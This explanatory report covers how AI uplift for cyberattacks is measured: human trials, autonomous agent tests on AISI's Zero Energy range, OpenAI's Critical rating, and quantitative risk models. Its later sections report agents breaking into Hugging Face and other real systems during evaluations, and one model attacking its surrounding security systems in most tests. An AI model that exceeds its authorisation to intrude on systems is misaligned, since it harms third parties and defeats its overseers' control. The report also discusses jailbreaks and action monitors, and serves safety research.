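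A real attacker can also take longer than eight hours. More time could have increased the uplift on the harder chains, where AI users might eventually have succeeded. It could have reduced the uplift on the easiest chain, because the control groups might have caught up by reading tutorials. Skill with AI tools also changes over time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but more if the same person had six months to learn.

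Participants in the control group may also cheat by using a chatbot, which is much easier to obtain than an experimental drug. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the official users, a true gain of 18 points would show up as about 14. Some researchers hand out laptops with restricted internet access. Others let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that the researchers can exclude their results.

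RAND's participants used models with safeguards on. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured what a novice could get from the products as sold, which is close to Microsoft's second rating, made after adding safeguards. Its results are less informative about an attacker who has a reliable jailbreak or an open-weight model with the safeguards removed. To measure how much the safeguards hindered participants, researchers would need a third group, assigned at random to models without safeguards. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not be enough, because people who asked for more dangerous things would have met more refusals.

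Safeguards can change during a study. A researcher working on a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing requests far more often after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. If this happens halfway through a five-month trial, early and late participants receive different treatments, even though the model's name stays the same. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version.

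The models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025 or earlier and were well behind the best available by the time the results came out. A trial in biology shows how much the age of the models can matter. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of novices who had attempted laboratory work with mid-2025 models. Those models had often given incorrect advice, and 2026 models did better on the same points. The novices had therefore been held back partly by the quality of the help, and not only by what they could do with written help.

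RAND's results became outdated just as quickly. Four weeks after publishing them, its researchers reported that newer models working as agents could solve all the challenges. A trial with people is hard to keep up to date because testing each new model requires recruiting more participants who have not already seen the answers.

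## Tests in which AI agents carry out the attack themselves

Four weeks after the results of its human trial came out, RAND published a retest in which AI agents attempted the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on a computer. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and usage fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge into their prompts and did little more than work around frozen processes.

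Aguirre and colleagues gave people eight hours, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains, even with a chatbot. RAND's retest used newer models and also let them act directly on a computer instead of advising a person. Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

No novices took part in the retest, so it did not measure human uplift either. A novice would first have to get the tool working. If, for example, 70% of novices could do that, the agent then always succeeded, and no novice could have finished without it, the uplift would be 70 percentage points. Sperisen and colleagues expect some non-technical people to find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but they think this barrier is dropping rapidly, partly because chatbots can explain what to do.

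### When the user no longer has to understand the answer

Basing a threshold on information means assuming that a person has to act on the model's answer, and many would-be attackers fail at that step. With an agent, the user only has to state a goal. They may never see the exploit and may not be able to read it.

Unreliable output also hinders an agent less than it hinders a novice. Suppose a model's scripts work 20% of the time. A novice who copies one from a chat window and can't debug it will usually fail, but an agent can run the script, read the error message and try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one would work 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. Someone grading single answers would call this model unreliable, although an agent built on it would usually succeed.

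The agents probably didn't need much scarce information either. Sperisen and colleagues point out that "script kiddies" used to need code from more skilled programmers even to exploit known vulnerabilities, whereas Claude Code can now write and run it on demand. An assessor who counted only information that is hard to get elsewhere might therefore find little uplift, even though the agents finished chains that almost no participant had completed. Linder and colleagues' contribution scale suits this case better, because its top grade is for full or near-full automation, even when the techniques are ordinary.

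In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an incomplete clean-up after an intrusion could make the next one cheaper. If testers don't fully reset the system between runs, a second model's score also partly reflects the first one's work.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

RAND's challenges were small and built to be solvable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested agents on a simulated network closer to that of a well-run company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models have now solved the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately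 planted way in.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections.

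Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details for it. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI gave the agents only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
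| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can solve this range reliably. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

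AISI reports that the two successful models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The network was new, so the models could not have memorised a solution during training.

### The setup error and other simplifications

AISI intended the models to break into the machines on the outside of the network first, but it misconfigured the range's router, so they could reach protected internal services without doing so. The results therefore provide little evidence about that first stage of the attack chain. The stage may be a serious bottleneck in practice, and the NCSC's first advice to organisations is to reduce and protect what they expose to the internet.

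The error doesn't explain the whole result, though. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, and if so, the access alone was not enough to solve the range. Real intruders also sometimes start with some inside access, for example after an employee opens a malicious attachment.

Other features made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had automated protection on individual machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.

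The range differs from real companies in some ways that could make it either easier or harder to attack. It is small, runs entirely on its own premises, and has no real users or neglected old systems. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, which the models would have had to deal with separately. But old systems and careless users give an attacker more ways in, so some real companies may be easier to break into than Zero Energy.

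### A floor for users with full access

If a model succeeds alone when given only a goal, an unskilled person with the same access could type in that goal and expect a similar result. The test therefore indicates the least such a person could expect to achieve against a similar network. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could improve the results.

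AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used per run, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and a failure may therefore only mean that the testers stopped too early.

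Measuring the uplift still requires a baseline. An unskilled person with web search would almost certainly fail on Zero Energy, so their uplift is close to the model's success rate. An expert team might also break in without the model, in which case the uplift would mostly be time and money saved. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its results don't show how large that saving would be.

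"Full access" is also a hard condition to meet. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, for example in public products. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 got past the model's refusals, but OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards. To repeat AISI's result, an attacker would have to keep an agent running for hours without any of these safeguards stopping it.

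RAND's retest used publicly available models on much easier tasks, so it shows a lower minimum level of capability, but one available to far more people. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

Neither test covers choosing a real target. AISI supplied both the network and the goal, whereas a criminal has to find a company worth attacking, work out what it has of value, and usually find a way to get paid. Agents may also be able to help with this part of the planning, but a high score on a range is not evidence that they can.

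### Why RAND wants active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. One reason is that passive tests, which have no such defenders, may soon be too easy to show differences between strong models. Zero Energy was already too easy the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, so they differed only in time and cost.

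A defender would make those differences matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance in each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. If these chances are independent, then:

chance of finishing = 0.95^(hours needed)

A run of 15.4 hours would succeed about 45% of the time and one of 42.6 hours about 11%, so the faster model would be about four times as likely to succeed on this defended network. If the team had a 20% chance of noticing in each hour, even the faster model would succeed only about 3% of the time. A real agent might hide its activity or do some of its work on its own machine, so these figures only illustrate how much defenders could lower a perfect score.

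Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that the results of tests with defenders would depend on the defenders' skill, and that such tests would be considerably more complex and expensive to build. A model might look harmless against an excellent team and dangerous against an average one, which makes the results hard to interpret. Testers could compare models by using the same defenders each time, but they would still have to decide which real organisations those defenders resemble.

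AI may also help defenders, which tests of offence alone do not measure. Officials at the NCSC are not confident that the two effects will cancel out. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin adds that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

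### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC responded to AISI's announcement on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation, but said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet recognised security standards. It also thought that defenders could probably detect such attacks, although detection helps only if someone is monitoring the network and responds in time.

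This is a fair reading of a test with no defenders. It leaves open what proportion of networks are vulnerable, because one simulated network can't show that. The NCSC's practical advice, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that organisations should remove unnecessary systems from the internet, patch the rest within hours rather than days, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

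The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that they are four to six months behind the best models. OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to those open models.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating, and OpenAI also gave it to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

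A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition refers to information, a human attacker's skill or a baseline. A model would therefore still be Critical if every rival model could do the same, even though withholding it would then achieve much less.

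OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first condition. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days during the test.

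In expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. Memorisation does not easily explain these results. OpenAI gives no number that would settle whether they amount to "many" critical systems, so that is a matter of judgement.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test that found a large improvement, but also a limit. It describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding zero-days in real software and hardware.

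| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to how hard the challenges are for these models. GPT-6 Astra scored zero at the highest difficulty level, so it could not yet do everything the testers could devise, but OpenAI's threshold does not require that.

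Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition, because the models received only a goal and worked out new methods for reaching it. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both models. This independent support is valuable because OpenAI otherwise grades its own models. However, the missing defenders and the setup error leave some doubt about how hardened the target was.

### From rules on answers to rules on actions

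The properties that make attack information high-quality matter differently when an agent does the work.

| Property | When a person uses the answer | When an agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A mistake may stop a novice | The agent can find and correct many mistakes by testing |
| Specific to a target | Somebody has to supply the details | The agent can collect many of them itself |
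| Complete | The person has to fill every gap | The agent can fill some gaps itself |
| Works when tried | Very important to anyone who cannot debug | Most important where one failure would alert a defender |
| Usable without expertise | Largely decides whether a novice benefits | Hardly matters, because the user only states a goal |
| Hard to get elsewhere | Largely decides whether the answer adds anything | Matters less, because fast and cheap use of known methods also helps an attacker |

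Developers need rules for AI agents that cover whose systems an agent may touch, whether the owner has agreed, and when the agent must stop. Martin's September article shows why assessing the quality of a model's information is a poor substitute for such rules. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases through basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Assessing only how sophisticated the models' knowledge was would have raised little concern.

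OpenAI now has classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. They can assess a series of actions together, which partly addresses the weakness of grading each request separately. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it considers high-risk. The company warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

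An agent can cause harm even if no user wants it to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uplift does not cover attacks that a model starts on its own initiative, so OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave agents very hard tasks in a simulation and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This kind of risk also helps explain why OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development. Even an unreleased agent can attack a real system, whereas a chatbot's dangerous answer does no harm until somebody uses it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some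 training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

Rules on information still matter for chat answers, particularly when the information is accurate and hard to get elsewhere. If a chatbot tells an expert where an unknown flaw is, later checks on the chatbot's actions can't stop the expert from writing the exploit on another computer, where the chatbot's developer can't see it.

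The other properties offer less protection than they did in 2025, even for chat. An attacker who cannot understand a strong model's answer can paste it into a less restricted agent and ask that agent to carry it out. RAND's retest suggests this could work, because one agent built on what a different model had left behind. So developers can no longer assume that an incomplete or highly technical answer is safe because a novice couldn't use it.

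## Risk models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy range shows that the model can take over one well-protected network. Estimating how much harm it could do also requires knowing how many criminals would use it, how often they would attack and how much each successful attack would cost the victim. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often skip these questions and treat a high test score as direct evidence of risk.

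A full risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. Ability tests identify the hazard but give only part of the evidence on frequency, because attackers may not adopt a tool that works. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. ChatGPT could write fluent phishing emails from its release in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably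 not what limited phishing, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. Some scammers also write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure how useful the model is to those scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to help with 100 technical tasks of the kind attackers face. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% of them correctly. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because this help sped up known techniques but did not enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks. They based this rating on judgement, without estimating attacks or losses, and RAND's retest with agents suggests that it is out of date.

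Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that testing many abilities gives early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will adopt. The disagreement is about what to conclude from the scores. Three research groups have since tried to connect the scores to what attackers could achieve.

### Why excellent help with an easy step may add little

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps have worked. If an attack has four steps with chances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, the third step is the bottleneck.

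| What the model changes | Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 5.1% |
| Raises the first step to 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 6.1% |
| Makes the first step certain | 1 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 6.4% |
| Raises the third step to 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 15.4% |

The information that raises the first step to 0.95 may be accurate, complete and easy to use, but it adds only one percentage point to the overall chance of success because the attacker already managed that step four times out of five. Even perfect help with that step could multiply the overall chance by no more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Mediocre help with the third step can triple the overall chance, even if the attacker still fails at that step 70% of the time.

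A grader who does not know which steps hold attackers back could therefore rank these two kinds of help in the wrong order. The bottleneck also varies between attackers, and for novices like those in RAND's trial it may be the first step.

However, this calculation covers only a single attempt, and an estimate of harm also has to include the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose the better information on the first step also saves enough time for an attacker to make 200 attempts a year instead of 100. Expected successes then rise from about 5 to about 12, mostly because of the extra attempts.

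### Google DeepMind's map of costly steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) wrote for Google DeepMind, uses cost as its measure of difficulty. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents, and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic.

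Ten Google security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards without AI, assuming that a typical Google security expert did the work. To find the expensive phases, the researchers converted the time into money using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
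|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (communicating with captured machines) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much a model can save an attacker. If it made weaponisation free, the average attack would cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as many attacks. Making installation free would allow only about 3% more attacks.

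The 10% rule defines a bottleneck loosely. If all seven phases cost the same, each would take about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. A phase that costs a Google expert little may be impossible for a novice. The dollar figures also depend heavily on which attacks the researchers included. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

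Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that target skills needed in the costly phases. It solved 11: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

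That conclusion applies to an early 2025 model that could issue only 30 commands per challenge. The method is still useful because it connects a score to a phase whose cost someone has estimated. It partly addresses Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point, since lower costs are one reason to adopt a tool. But solving 30% of malware challenges does not mean malware becomes 30% cheaper. The researchers charted potential savings but gave no figure for the change in the number of attacks or the harm. The experts gave ranges and rated their own confidence, but the published averages have no error margins.

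### Nine estimates of yearly losses

A more complete answer came in December 2025 from a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, with Swanda among its members. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the economic damage from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic form:

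expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

As in the invented attack, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. The team did not ask its experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because even if AI made one of them certain to succeed, the overall chance would be multiplied by at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18.

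The researchers first used past incidents, published statistics and expert review to estimate all four factors for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then linked the factors to two tests, Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. For each of the selected tasks, experts estimated what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could complete that task and all the easier ones.

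Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This took too long to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five fictional experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from each expert's range to produce a spread of possible losses for each scenario.

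Expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. The largest relative rise was in phishing by amateurs. Losses rose further if attackers had a model that could complete every task in both tests. No single factor explained most of the increase across all scenarios, and low-skilled attackers did not consistently gain more than highly skilled ones.

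Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, attempts by 10%, the chance of success by 50% and the loss per success by 10%. Total losses rise to 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 2.18 times the baseline. The team uses logarithms to turn this multiplication into a sum, so that each factor can be given a share of the increase. The chance of success accounts for ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.18, or about 52%. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss the other 48%, which is the omission Lukošiūtė and Swanda complained about.

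The largest estimated increase is for phishing, but this result deserves particular caution. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion, so the link between the tests and the attack is especially weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable test of social engineering.

The two estimated falls, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts sometimes reasoned that AI would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. For example, if the baseline losses are equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million or $9 million, the average is $4 million. Narrowing the range to $1 million, $2 million or $3 million lowers the average to $2 million, even though the middle value is the same.

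Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest comparing scenarios instead. These comparisons also need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on estimates from one language model, which sometimes rated the risk lower for an AI that could do harder tasks, contrary to its instructions.

### Phishing as a network of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes an approach that gives defenders a larger role. It recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but theirs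 leave out how defenders might respond to AI.

In the Berkeley example, the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. This depends on things like how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email. The inputs could include test scores, reports of real attacks, expert opinion and human trials such as RAND's.

The published network is only an illustration and has no overall risk estimate, but Jackson and colleagues cite experimental results that show how such an estimate could work. In a study by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on a link in personalised emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Emails by human experts had about the same click rate as the AI system's. The study also found that an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. The table combines these figures with an invented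 figure of 90% for the share of phishing emails that an existing filter stops.

| Emails and filter | Get past the filter | Clicked if they get through | Clicked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails, existing filter | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| AI-written emails, existing filter | 10% | 54% | 5.4% |
| AI-written emails, AI filter | 2.75% | 54% | 1.5% |

AI makes the attacker's emails 4.5 times as effective, but most of that gain disappears when the company also uses AI. A real filter might do worse against emails designed to evade it, and criminals could also use AI to send more emails. Even so, a test of only the model's writing would miss the effect of AI on defence, which matters almost as much as its effect on attacks.

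The network can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. If half of the phishing emails that reach employees are AI-written and somebody clicks on one, the chance that AI wrote it is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. An investigator could use this kind of reasoning to estimate how much AI contributed to a rise in successful attacks.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address. The networks would also need regular restructuring as attackers and defences change. Even a precise estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which the researchers regard as a question for society.

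Their phishing statistics depend heavily on the period chosen. They cite a 311% rise in attacks recorded by the Anti-Phishing Working Group between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda used the same group's data to argue that AI had not caused a surge. Both can be right about the numbers, because nearly half of the five-year period came before ChatGPT. Measuring AI's effect from the rise would require an estimate of how much phishing would have grown anyway.

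### How wrong the estimates could be

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If one expert's estimate is twice another's for each of the four factors, their estimates of yearly loss differ by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Differences also compounded in the ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

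Agreement with human experts would not prove the estimates right either. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI ability. Trials could replace some of the guesses, particularly about novices. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that a trial can only measure existing AI.

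A different problem with the two tests is that their scales end at the hardest task. In October 2025, the best scores in the team's risk models were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so scores could still rise a lot. Agents have since solved much harder problems, including Zero Energy. Once a model can complete every task, the risk estimate stops rising, even if later models are much more capable. Researchers can add harder tests, but they then need new estimates from the experts.

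Attackers can also skip steps in the model. The Cl0p ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A model that required encryption would include a step the group no longer needs. Attackers may also find another way past a bottleneck. If the invented attack had two independent routes through its third step, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of getting through would be 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. The attack's overall chance of success would nearly double, from 5% to about 10%, without either route becoming easier.

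Entirely new attacks are even harder to include. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If the baseline number of such attacks is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to guess the new number directly, with no past attacks for comparison.

Leaving out defenders, by contrast, raises the estimates. Murray and colleagues left them out partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, and some NCSC officials have similar worries. But defenders can still benefit from AI even if they adopt it more slowly. If quicker patching halved the AI-assisted chance of success at the third step of the invented attack, from 0.3 to 0.15, the overall chance of success would fall from about 15% to 8%. The nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. The team suggests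 multiplying the estimates by the chance of getting that access, which would lower them where safeguards work.

Some omissions raise the estimates and others lower them, so the results can't be treated as an upper or lower limit. An average can also hide the outcomes that matter most to a regulator. A guaranteed loss of $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value, but only the second could reach California's threshold for a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

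Jackson and colleagues propose checking such models against events by giving a network only the information available before a known incident, such as the 2025 spying operation that used Claude, and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident. Checking estimates of yearly losses would be harder. Companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals seldom publish their failures, so even the number of attempts is uncertain.
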